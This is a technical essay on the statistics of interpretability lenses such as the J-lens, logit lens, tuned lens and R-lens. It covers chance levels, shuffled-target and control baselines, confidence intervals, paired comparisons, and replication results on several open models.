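Reading a single layer gives the fewest accidental matches, but concepts can appear at different depths. Suppose four targets each reach the top 10 at only one layer, and it is a different layer for each. The recovery rate is 25% at each of those layers and 100% for the four layers together. If $R_\ell(k)$ is the rate at layer $\ell$ alone and $R_B(k)$ is the rate for the best rank over a band $B$, then

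$$\max_{\ell \in B} R_\ell(k) \;\le\; R_B(k) \;\le\; \sum_{\ell \in B} R_\ell(k)$$

For reassembled words, Yang and colleagues reported the score at a model's best layer, which is a different quantity from a score over a band of layers. Picking the best layer from the test results also adds bias, because the highest of 30 noisy rates probably overstates that layer's true rate.

Gong and colleagues fixed a band of layers for each model before running their test. They used the J-lens matrices and ordinary text to find consecutive layers where the lens arranged the vocabulary similarly and its top token tended to persist across positions. They stopped before the last layers, where the lens mostly predicts the next token. The band runs from layer 4 to 29 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and from 34 to 75 in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80, so it starts proportionally later in the larger model.

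*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* instead uses the band from Gurnee and colleagues, which runs from 38% to 92% of the model's depth. This choice also doesn't depend on the test labels. But judging by the two Llama models, a band from one model may not suit another.

The choice of position can matter as much as the choice of layer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. One question asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the first number was clearest at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. An experimenter who read only the final position could find the sum and wrongly conclude that the model had never retrieved the first number.

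Searching more layers doesn't help if the lens doesn't work on them. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times and so has 192 places to search at each position. A J-lens that targeted the end of the last loop gave only punctuation in the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop onward. With the original lens, searching the first three loops, which make up three quarters of the places, would have added accidental matches and almost no real ones.

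Averaging over places avoids this inflation, because searching more places doesn't change the expected average for uninformative states. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how many of the top 10 J-lens tokens belong to a list of English and Chinese words such as "false" and "mistaken", then averages the count over all the tokens of a response and over layers 16 to 28 of a 36-layer model. But a concept that appears strongly at only one layer will barely affect the average.

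### The chance formula

Assume that an uninformative state puts the vocabulary in random order. The target is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $V$, so it misses the top $k$ in one place with probability $1 - k/V$. It misses in all of $m$ independent places with that probability multiplied by itself $m$ times. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$c(k, m) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{V}\right)^m$$

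The table uses Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

| Places searched | $k = 1$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ | $k = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 30 (30 layers, one position) | 0.02% | 0.23% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 1,500 (30 layers, 50 positions) | 1.2% | 11% | 69% | over 99.9% |

When these percentages are small, they are close to $mk/V$, so doubling the number of places has the same effect as doubling the cutoff. Searching 1,500 places with a cutoff of 10 gives the same chance level as searching one place with a cutoff of about 14,000. Accepting three word forms instead of one roughly triples the chance level when it is small.

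An experimenter can also start from an acceptable chance level and solve for the cutoff $k$. A search over 30 layers keeps the chance level below 1% if $k$ is at most 42. No cutoff is strict enough for a search over 1,500 places, since even $k = 1$ gives a chance level of 1.2%.

Other summaries also need a chance level. Wang and Reid compare a token's rank with a baseline of about $V/2$, which is around 64,000 for this vocabulary. This baseline is correct for one random list, but the median best rank falls to about 2,900 over 30 random lists and to 59 over 1,500. The normalized area with a ceiling of 1,000 is about 0.03 for 30 random lists and 0.43 for 1,500, so a lens that orders every list at random might seem moderately good when 1,500 lists are searched.

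### Why real chance levels differ

Neighbouring layers usually give similar lists, because each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives. If the 30 layers behaved like six independent ones, the chance level at $k = 10$ would fall from 0.23% to about 0.05%. The formula therefore probably overestimates the chance level if every token is equally likely to have any rank.

Some tokens, however, rank high almost everywhere. A model with no information about the context would do best to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A token that is 100 times as common as another would then have a logit about 4.6 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 100. A lens that uses the same unembedding matrix can show some of this preference at earlier layers. To see how, split the state $h$ into the average state $\bar h$ and this prompt's deviation from it. Leaving out the final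 normalization, a lens with matrix $M$ gives token $w$ the score

$$s_w = \langle u_w, M\bar h \rangle + \langle u_w, M(h - \bar h) \rangle$$

The term with $\bar h$ is the same for every prompt, so it gives some tokens a permanent head start.

Each list has $k$ places at the top, so the average pass rate over the whole vocabulary is still $k/V$ per state. But test targets aren't a random sample of the vocabulary, which also contains word fragments, pieces of code and tokens from many other languages. Suppose a common English word is in the top 10 for 3% of unrelated states. Its chance level over 30 layers is 3% if the layers always pass or fail together and 60% if they are independent. Both figures are far above the 0.23% in the table.

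Gurnee and colleagues had this problem with Template Lens, their method for multi-token concepts. A small set of words ranked near the top on many unrelated transcripts. Removing those words from the vocabulary worked well, though they call the fix unprincipled. In a recovery experiment, removing them would also improve the ranks of the remaining words, so every lens being compared would need the same treatment.

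Brauer and colleagues correct more directly for tokens that score highly regardless of the example. They apply the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtract each token's average score across examples, and combine the results across positions. The hidden value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples, depending on the model and task. Because they combine the scores before ranking, the target doesn't get a separate chance to pass at each position. Subtracting the average can hide a real target if many examples share it, so this method needs a varied set of answers.

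### Better baselines

The formula can't account for both correlated layers and favoured tokens, so an experimenter has to measure the chance level using baselines with the same layers, positions and cutoff as the main test.

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted rankings | The search covered so many places that a random order would succeed | The target ranks high on every prompt |
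| Targets shuffled between items | The target ranks high on every prompt | The state represents only the topic |
| Control word with similar frequency and category | The state represents only the topic, or favours common words | The prompt's wording suggests the target |
| Paired prompt that needs a different concept | The shared wording or type of question produces the target | Words that differ between the prompts suggest the target |

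#### Permuted rankings

Gong and colleagues calculated the expected result of randomly reordering the list at each layer. With the target phrase supplied as a candidate, random ordering would put it in the top 10 for 0.14% to 0.33% of prompts, depending on the model. Their method recovered it for at least 80%.

The random figures for the two Llama models match the chance formula, which gives 0.20% for a band of 26 layers and 0.33% for a band of 42. This checks the arithmetic, but the permuted baseline is no more realistic than the formula, because independent random orders have no correlation between layers and no favoured tokens.

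#### Shuffled targets

To shuffle the targets, the experimenter looks for one item's target in another item's states. For example, they might look for "spider", the target for a prompt about webs, in the states from a prompt about the currency of Italy. If "spider" reaches the top 10 there as often as it does for the prompt about webs, we learn nothing about either prompt from finding it. Because this baseline uses real words and real states, it includes the effects of token frequency and correlated layers.

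There is no need to settle for one random shuffle. If $r_i^*(w_j)$ is the best rank of item $j$'s target in item $i$'s states, the average over all mismatched pairs is

$$\hat c(k) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbf{1}[\, r_i^*(w_j) \le k \,]$$

With 103 items, this uses 10,506 pairs and needs no further runs of the model, because the lens has already scored every token. If two items share a target or any accepted words, the experimenter has to leave out that pair and reduce the denominator to match.

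The baseline also gives a rough estimate of how many targets the lens really found. Suppose it truly finds a share $p$ of the targets and hits the rest by accident at rate $c$. The observed rate is then $R = p + (1 - p)c$, which gives

$$p = \frac{R - c}{1 - c}$$

If the observed rate is 75% and the chance level is 69%, the lens finds only about 19% of targets other than by chance. This estimate assumes that accidental hits are equally likely for every target the lens fails to find, so it is less reliable if a few common words produce most of the accidental hits.

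#### Control words

A control word should be about as common as the target, belong to the same category and have the same form, including any leading space. For "Spain", "Poland" would be a reasonable choice. "Portugal" may be too strict, since a prompt about Spain could also raise the rank of "Portugal". Using several control words per target reduces the influence of any one poor choice.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* applies the same idea to sets of words. It adds up the probabilities of words related to evaluation and subtracts the total for a control set, which cancels anything that raises both totals equally, such as a general preference for common English words.

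Control words can also show when a faint signal is meaningless. Wang and Reid tracked the concept "Italy" in Ouro-2.6B with the prompt about the country shaped like a boot. They used a fitted matrix to carry the state from the second loop into the third. In the resulting state, the "Italy" component was about a tenth of its size in the real third-loop state and no longer stood out from the control.

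#### Paired prompts

In one control, Gong and colleagues replaced a prompt's state with that of a partner prompt, which involves the same relation but requires a different concept. They kept the candidates and scoring fixed. They read a single layer in each model and ranked the original target against both the full vocabulary and the candidates. The table shows how often the target reached the top 10.

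| Model | With the prompt's own state | With its partner's state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.9% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.5% | 3.9% |

The target's rank clearly depends on which state the method reads. But the rates with the partner's state are much higher than a random order would give. At one layer, the formula predicts about 0.008% for the Llama models, while the measured rates are roughly 90 and 500 times as high. Some phrases may rank high on every prompt, or the state may represent a general type of concept that suits both prompts. In either case, the permuted baseline would have greatly understated the chance level.

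This control used only 98 to 204 of the 1,200 pairs per model, because both prompts in a pair had to already have their own target among the candidates. The rates with the prompt's own state therefore come from easier cases than those in the main test.

Paired prompts can also keep the text at the reading position identical. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict that word, "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens lists for the passage. When they asked for the word's part of speech instead, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. Since the passage was the same, the difference must come from the question. But it may come from the question's wording rather than the task, because only one question contained the phrase "part of speech", which may itself make "adjective" rank higher.

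### Instructed thoughts

The instructed-thought experiments of Gurnee and colleagues combine the widest search with the strictest cutoff, because a target has to reach rank 1 but can do so at any layer and position. They asked the model to copy a sentence and either told it to focus on a category item or an arithmetic expression, told it to ignore the item or expression, or only mentioned it.

They tried five to eight phrasings of each condition:

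| Condition | What the prompt does | How often the target reached rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Doesn't name the target | Almost never |
| Mention | Names the target without an instruction | On most trials |
| Focus | Tells the model to concentrate on it | Slightly more often than with a mention |
| Ignore | Says that it is irrelevant to the task | Much less often than with a mention |
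| Don't think | Forbids thinking about it | About as often as with a mention |

The rate is near zero without an instruction, so the search is not too wide and the target words do not rank high everywhere. The sentence has around ten tokens, so searching 25 layers covers about 250 places. For a vocabulary the size of Llama's, the formula gives a chance rate of about 0.2% at $k = 1$, which is consistent with the near-zero rate.

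The no-instruction prompt omits both the instruction and the target word, so the fairer comparison is with a prompt that only mentions the word. Compared with that prompt, the instruction to focus adds little.

The ignore condition is better evidence of control, because on every model tested the target appears much less often even though the prompt names it. The wording matters a great deal, though, since forbidding the thought had almost no effect.

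In another task, the model silently counted the characters in a line of text. The score was the share of top-ranked number tokens in the lens output that matched the line's true width. It isn't comparable with the other rates, which are shares of trials. For Opus 4.5, the score ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the prompt told the model to focus, so an experiment with only one phrasing could have produced almost any score in that range.

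### Sampling error

A baseline accounts for accidental matches, but the recovery rate also depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the rate on similar prompts. With $n$ items and an observed rate $\hat p$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. A method that produces such intervals will include the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

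Gong and colleagues used 103 prompts with single-token targets from the published J-lens multihop set. If a lens recovered the target on 50 of them, its rate would be 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 58%. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers that each use about 100 prompts is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Halving the interval's width requires about four times as many prompts, so an interval of 5 points either side of 50% requires nearly 400.

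The Wilson interval also works near zero, so it suits controls. If none of 103 control words reaches the top $k$, the simpler formula $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ gives a range from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval extends to 3.6%, so an experimenter can't claim that the true control rate is below 1%.

Both formulas assume the items are independent. The 2,400 prompts of Gong and colleagues form 1,200 pairs, and if the two prompts in a pair always succeeded or failed together, the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide. The instructed-thought trials share a small number of phrasings, so running thousands of trials would not remove the uncertainty about wording. An experimenter can account for the dependence by resampling whole pairs or phrasings when estimating the interval.

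### Comparing two lenses on the same items

Two lenses usually read the same saved states, so the experimenter can compare them item by item. Items that both lenses recover, or that both miss, don't favour either lens. The evidence comes from the items on which they disagree. Suppose lens A recovers 50 of 103 targets and lens B recovers 60. Their separate intervals, 39% to 58% and 49% to 67%, overlap considerably. The same totals can arise in very different ways:

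| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both lenses recover the target | 48 | 30 |
| Only lens A does | 2 | 20 |
| Only lens B does | 12 | 30 |
| Neither does | 41 | 23 |
| Difference in recovery rate, with 95% interval | 9.7 points (2.8 to 16.6) | 9.7 points (−3.6 to 23.0) |
| McNemar $p$-value | 0.013 | 0.20 |

McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If $a$ targets are recovered only by lens A and $b$ only by lens B, the exact two-sided $p$-value for unequal counts is

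$$p = 2 \sum_{j=0}^{\min(a,b)} \binom{a+b}{j} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{a+b}$$

This is the probability of a split at least as uneven if both lenses were equally likely to win each disagreement. Lens B wins 12 of 14 disagreements in case 1, which would be unusual by chance, and 30 of 50 in case 2, which would not be unusual.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the J-lens and the logit lens on the same 125 prompts to look for true answers that the model Minerva-7B was suppressing. With a cutoff of 10, the J-lens identified 25 such prompts, and the logit lens identified 21 of those 25 and no others. If the two lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same lens with probability 0.125 (the two-sided $p$-value), so the result is suggestive at best.

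Whether those four cases are included depends on the cutoff. The true answer ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens, so a cutoff of 7 would have excluded all four for both lenses, and a cutoff of 21 would have included them all.

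## Comparing projection methods by their recovery rates

When two lenses are applied to the same saved states with the same targets and cutoff, any difference in their recovery rates comes from the projection. In published comparisons, the J-lens has a higher recovery rate than the logit lens and the tuned lens when the target is an intermediate concept. The tuned lens has the highest rate when the target is the model's next token, and whether the J-lens or the logit lens comes second depends on the model and the layer.

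### Intermediate concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues ran the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens on their six prompt sets and compared the normalized areas under the recovery curves. The J-lens had the largest area on every set. They plot the scores and describe the gaps in words:

| Prompt set | J-lens compared with logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | Modestly ahead | Behind both |
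| Association | Modestly ahead | Recovers almost nothing |
| Multilingual | Substantially ahead | Behind both |
| Order of operations | Substantially ahead | Behind both |
| Poetry | Substantially ahead | Recovers almost nothing |
| Typo | Substantially ahead | Behind both |

The scoring rule may understate the J-lens's advantage. It scores each concept by its best rank at any layer, so a lens gets the same credit even if it finds the concept only in late layers. On the prompt about the colour of the fourth planet, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58 on the 100-point scale. Above that, it showed "Mars", as the J-lens did. The rule counts "Mars" as found by both lenses, although the J-lens was readable across many more layers.

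The tuned lens does badly because words the model is likely to output fill the top of its lists. On single prompts, "Mars", "big" and "nine" appeared at some layers but too low in the lists to count, so a looser cutoff would recover some of them. The tuned lens does worst on association and poetry, where the next token is just a period or a line break.

The J-lens's lead doesn't seem to depend on one particular fit. Gurnee and colleagues tried five versions, averaging the derivatives by mean and by median, and the scores changed little. Even a J-lens fitted on only 10 sequences beat both other lenses. But the comparison covers only one model, whose weights are not public, so tests on open models are the main way to check the result.

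### The same prompt sets on a small model

*The Jacobian lens* repeats part of this comparison on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Fitting its J-lens on 100 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, took about 11 hours on a laptop. The table shows the normalized areas, computed from each target's best rank over layers 1 to 23.

| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
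| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens again scores highest on all six sets, but the margins differ from those in Sonnet 4.5, where its lead was modest on multihop and substantial on poetry. Here its multihop score is twice the logit lens's, and their poetry scores are almost the same.

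Some of these gaps are large in terms of ranks. For example, with a ceiling of 1,000, the two typo scores would correspond to geometric mean ranks of about 5 and 51 if every target ranked within the ceiling.

The association and poetry scores are close to chance, which is about 0.01 for randomly ordered lists at 23 layers with the same ceiling and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. A lead of 0.008 on poetry is therefore little evidence for either lens. A model this small may not represent its rhyme before it finishes the first line, in which case no lens could detect it that early.

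The J-lens's advantage also varies by layer. At layer 17, its best layer, the J-lens ranked 59.5% of the intermediate concepts higher than the logit lens did. In the early layers, it ranked 15.8% of them higher. The run didn't include a tuned lens, so it doesn't test whether the tuned lens comes last.

### The R-lens

The developers of the R-lens compared it with the J-lens on prompts similar to those in five of the six sets, leaving out order of operations. They checked whether the concept was in the top 10 at each layer, then averaged the results over layers and sets. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model they tested. It did better on all the other models, both over the first half of the layers and over all of them. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

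Averaging over layers rewards a lens for finding a concept early and keeping it in view. The developers' examples show how much this matters:

| Token at the reading position | Target | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | Appears at layer 2 | Appears at layer 14 |
| "Jordan" | basketball | Appears at layer 4 | Appears at layer 20 |
| "aganst" (misspelled) | against | Rank 1 at layer 4 | Never appears |
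| "Verona" | Italy | Rank 1 at about layer 5 | Ranks below 1,000th |

In a search over all layers, both lenses would recover "Japan" and "basketball", but only the R-lens would recover "against" and "Italy". The developers say most concepts appear in later layers, where the J-lens recovers them too. They recommend the R-lens mainly for following a computation from layer to layer, and less for detecting whether a concept is present.

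The R-lens can still do better when the search covers a band of layers, as it did for the multi-token concepts of Gong and colleagues. Its clear lists at early layers give their method more first tokens to build phrases from.

The claim that the advantage grows with model size needs some care. For the multihop and multilingual sets, the developers kept only the questions that each model answered correctly. This is sound for comparing the two lenses within one model, because both are tested on the same questions. But larger models answer more questions correctly, so comparisons across model sizes use different sets of questions.

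To estimate how early a lens could succeed, the developers also trained linear classifiers to distinguish ten concepts of one kind, such as ten famous athletes, and noted the first layer where a classifier was at least 99% accurate. The R-lens found the concept closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, the R-lens found it before that layer, so the classifier's layer is only a rough guide to when the information becomes available.

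### Next-token prediction reverses the order

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens predicted Sonnet 4.5's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every layer, as expected from its training. The J-lens was worst. Through most of the network, its predictions diverged more from the model's output than those of the logit lens, which has no correction. They consider this desirable, because the J-lens isn't meant to anticipate the output.

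The method with the highest recovery rate therefore depends on the target. An experimenter who chose a lens for its agreement with the model's output would pick the tuned lens and then find almost no intermediate concepts in the poetry set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly distinguishes the logit lens and tuned lens, which mainly estimate the next token, from the J-lens, which estimates how the current state influences outputs.

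Wang and Reid used a J-lens to map states across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. The lens's top token matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time, but it was still "Italy" on the prompt about the country shaped like a boot. When they carried states from one loop of Ouro-2.6B to the next, "Italy" disappeared, even though those states were closer to the real ones (cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45, against 0.19 for Qwen). They conclude that you can't tell from overall agreement whether a lens is usable over long distances.

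Their explanation is that the effect of a state on distant layers varies from prompt to prompt, so most of it cancels out in the average. A few directions have a consistent effect, which remains after averaging. If those directions correspond to nameable concepts, the lens can keep "Italy" while losing nearly everything else about the state. One prompt is weak evidence for a general account, but it shows that a 2% agreement rate doesn't rule out a useful lens.

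#### A lens can improve on both targets

Better concept recovery doesn't have to mean worse next-token prediction. Yan and colleagues scored several versions of the J-lens on Qwen3-8B in both ways, fitting all of them on the same 200 examples. For next tokens, they counted back from the last layer to see how many layers in a row had the true next token at the top. For concepts, they counted the combinations of layer and position with the concept in the top 10. These are averages over the six sets:

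| Position pairs used to build the lens | Next-token layers | Concept cells |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| The 20% with the largest effects | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Only pairs at the same position | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except pairs at the same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs improved both next-token prediction and concept recovery, and removing the same-position pairs worsened both. Yan and colleagues had hoped to separate the two abilities this way, but they report that the abilities are more closely connected than they expected. A lens built only from same-position pairs was slightly better at next-token prediction and slightly worse at concept recovery, and so was one built from the strongest 1% of pairs. But the 20% version shows that a lens can improve at both, so the tuned lens's poor concept recovery is probably a consequence of its training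 objective.

### The replication attempt on GPT-2

An attempt to replicate the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 found that the logit lens did better at almost every layer. It compared median ranks at each layer, using 60 prompts. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at 1 of 23 layers, where both median ranks were about 220 and differed by one place.

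The target was the token that GPT-2 ranked first in its final output. The J-lens also did worst on this kind of target in Sonnet 4.5, so the two results agree. The replication didn't test for intermediate concepts, so it doesn't show whether the J-lens would recover them in GPT-2.

One test, which used the tokens one to five places further on, was closer to the J-lens's purpose. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was about 8 to 9 nats worse at every distance. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was about 5 nats for the nearest token and about 7 for the other four.

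These gaps are harder to dismiss, because the J-lens averages over effects on later positions. However, a lens can have a gap in log-probability because it ranks the right token low, or because it orders tokens reasonably but gives far too much probability to the top few. Also, most upcoming tokens in ordinary text are function words and punctuation, which the J-lens may represent poorly even when it shows concepts well.

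#### Token frequency

GPT-2's final normalization adds an offset, which gives each token the same head start in every list, whichever lens produced it. The replication compared these head starts with the logarithm of each token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. The correlation was 0.656, so common tokens tend to rank high whatever the state contains. Subtracting the head start changed the median ranks at the earliest layer dramatically:

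| Lens | With the offset | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| J-lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. But much of the logit lens's apparent success at the earliest layer came from common words, since its median rank was 43 with the offset and 910 without it. The J-lens's median rank without the offset was worse than the median of about 25,000 that a random order of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give, so the fitted matrix was pushing the correct token down the list.

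#### A false win

The replication then tried to clean up the J-lens by keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix and setting the rest to zero. The J-lens now won at 7 of 11 layers. Three observations led the replicator to reject this result:

- The top five tokens were always generic filler, such as commas and spaces.
- Only nine different tokens ever came first across the 60 prompts.
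- The surviving entries belonged mostly to two components of the GPT-2 vector that are known for extreme values in any text.

The reduced lens gave nearly the same list for every prompt. That list scores well because common tokens are often the correct next token. Shuffling the targets between prompts would reveal this, because the lens would score about as well with another prompt's target as with the right one. Counting the distinct top tokens is a quicker check and needs no extra computation.

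#### Fitting choices

The replication fitted its first J-lens on 30 sequences. Increasing this to 150 hardly helped, and the median rank at the first layer was still above 11,000. Leaving out the start of each fitting sequence helped much more, though the J-lens still did worse in every comparison. The average of the early layers' median ranks fell from 8,320 with every position included to 1,937 without the first 16 positions and 408 without the first 32.

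Gurnee and colleagues also tried leaving out the first several tokens, but found no meaningful improvement in Sonnet 4.5. So a fitting choice that makes little difference in one model can change ranks twentyfold in another. The logit lens also suits GPT-2 unusually well, and Belrose and colleagues describe it as working reasonably well there. It seems to be the better tool for reading GPT-2's own predictions, but whether it is also better for reading GPT-2's concepts remains untested.

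### Larger open models

*JLence*, a code repository that reimplements the J-lens for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, contains a similar next-token test with less one-sided results. The test measures how often each lens's top token matches the model's own prediction.

| Model | Layers | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Middle | Level or behind | Level or ahead |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 10.7% | 2.7% |
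| Gemma-2-9B | 19 to 26 | 11% to 14% | 6% to 8% |

On the two larger models, the J-lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens in these layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens overtakes it later, and both reach 100% at the last layer. This differs somewhat from the result for Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was the worst predictor through most of the network. The two results use different measures, and a lens can get the top token right more often but still have a worse distribution overall. The tuned lens has a clear advantage on next tokens because of its training, but neither the J-lens nor the logit lens is consistently better than the other.

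*JLence* also tracks the rank of "Paris" on a prompt for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. "Paris" is the correct answer, so it is an output target. Ranks in the repository start at 0.

| Model | Rank of "Paris" with the J-lens | Rank with the logit lens in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 to 4 at layers 7 to 13 | 173 to 7,962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 to 61 at layers 8 to 10 | 50,000 to 120,000 |
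| Gemma-2-2B | About 89 at layers 7 and 8 | 5,000 to 192,000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000 to 150,000 |

The J-lens ranks "Paris" in the top 100 12 to 26 layers earlier than the logit lens does. If the search included the last layer, both lenses would count as successful despite this difference.

"Paris" may appear early because the model has already computed the answer. Or the state may represent the Eiffel Tower, and the J-lens may show "Paris" because text about the tower usually goes on to mention the city. Asking for the country's currency instead would help distinguish these explanations. If "Paris" ranked just as high when the answer was "euro", its presence would not show that the model had computed the capital.

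This is a single prompt, so it can't provide a recovery rate. Broader support for the J-lens comes from *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, where Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B: the model keeps intermediate variables in a kind of working memory, and the J-lens gives access to it.

### Does a trained lens read the state or predict from it?

A trained lens can recover the next token early in the network. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured Hit@k, the share of positions where the token the model finally predicts is in the lens's top $k$.

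On the two 32-billion-parameter models, their introduction gives a Hit@1 of about 20% at layer 1, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. Their results section gives 28% to 33% for the same layer, perhaps because it covers other models as well. They divide the network into three parts according to how the lens matrices change with depth:

| Part of the network | Average share of layers | Trained lens, Hit@1 | Logit lens, Hit@1 |
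|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | From 20% to 35% | About 1% |
| Middle | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3% to 10% |
| Last | 21% | Rises further | 30% to 50% |

Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the earliest layers already contain information about the next token, in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode. They propose that early layers store several candidates at once and later layers select among them. Their evidence is that Hit@5 is about twice Hit@1 at layer 1, and the two rates get closer with depth.

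There is a simpler explanation for the early layers. The state at layer 1 still identifies the current token clearly, and some tokens have predictable successors. The lens could learn those pairs from training on millions of tokens, and then predict the next token even if the state encodes only the current one.

In an invented example, "New" is followed by "York" 40% of the time, "Zealand" 15%, "Jersey" 12%, "Orleans" 8% and "England" 5%. A lens that uses only the current token will always rank these five in this order after "New", so its Hit@1 there is 40% and its Hit@5 is 80%. Hit@5 is twice Hit@1, as in the real data, even though the state contains no candidates.

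Lombardo and colleagues checked their lenses for overfitting and found almost equal losses on training and held-out text. This result is consistent with both explanations, because "York" follows "New" in held-out text as well. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

#### Controls that would separate them

The most direct control is a limit on what the current token alone can predict. If $x$ is the current token and $y$ is the token that the model finally ranks first, no lens that knows only $x$ can have a Hit@1 above

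$$B = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_y P(y \mid x)$$

$B$ is the score from always guessing the token that most often follows the current one. A lens that clearly beats $B$ on held-out text must be using information in the state beyond the current token, such as an earlier word that attention has brought in. A score below $B$ doesn't establish this.

A second option is to train the same kind of lens on the vectors that enter the first layer. In these models, those vectors depend only on the current token, so any success the lens has there must come from its training data. Subtracting that score from the score at layer 1 gives a reasonable estimate of what the first layer contributed. This comparison is fairer than the limit $B$ in one respect, because a single matrix may not be able to store every common pair.

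The experimenter can also keep the current token the same and change the context. "The Statue of Liberty is in New" and "Wellington is the capital of New" end in the same token but need different continuations. A lens that relies only on the current token would give the same list for both. If "York" ranks above "Zealand" for the first prompt and below it for the second, the state must contain some information from the context.

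These controls matter less for the J-lens and logit lens, which have no training target to learn word pairs from. The J-lens can still add its own associations, as the "Paris" example suggests, but they come from the average behaviour of the model's later layers.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both lenses need to come from the same version of the model. Ni and Zou found that the published J-lens for their Gemma model came from the base version, but their experiment used the instruction-tuned one. They fitted a new J-lens on the instruction-tuned model with 100 WikiText sequences and kept the old one as a secondary check. The logit lens uses the weights of the model being tested, so the base version's J-lens would have been at a disadvantage.

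The items and targets also have to be the same for each method, as do any rules for dropping items. If an experimenter removes the prompts on which one lens gives meaningless lists, the comparison is no longer fair to the other lens. Ni and Zou applied their exclusions before looking at ranks. For example, they removed any token that belonged to two entities in the same item, since its rank could not show which entity the state represented.

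If one of the lenses predicts next tokens, it may score higher at positions where the next token is related to the concept. Reporting recovery rates separately for these positions and the rest shows how much of the lens's score comes from this relationship.

The choice of layers alone can determine the result. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens starts to show intermediate concepts at about layer 38 on the 100-point scale, and the logit lens at about layer 62. Scoring only the band from 38 to 58 would make the logit lens look useless, while scoring the band from 62 to 92 would make the two methods look much more alike. Researchers often choose the band based on where the J-lens works, which gives it an advantage. Reporting results for every layer alongside the band's score lets readers see whether the choice of band favored the J-lens.

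Between layers 38 and 58, the directions that the J-lens and logit lens assign to the same token become more similar, with average cosine similarity rising from near 0 to about 0.7. The two lenses' top tokens still rarely agree in that range, so comparing their matrices can't replace comparing the token ranks they produce.

Both lenses must use the same cutoff $k$, but their chance levels may differ because each lens tends to rank different tokens highly. The experimenter therefore has to shuffle the targets separately for each lens and compare how far each lens's score exceeds its own shuffled baseline. For example, the sparsified J-lens on GPT-2 would have a high raw score and a baseline nearly as high.

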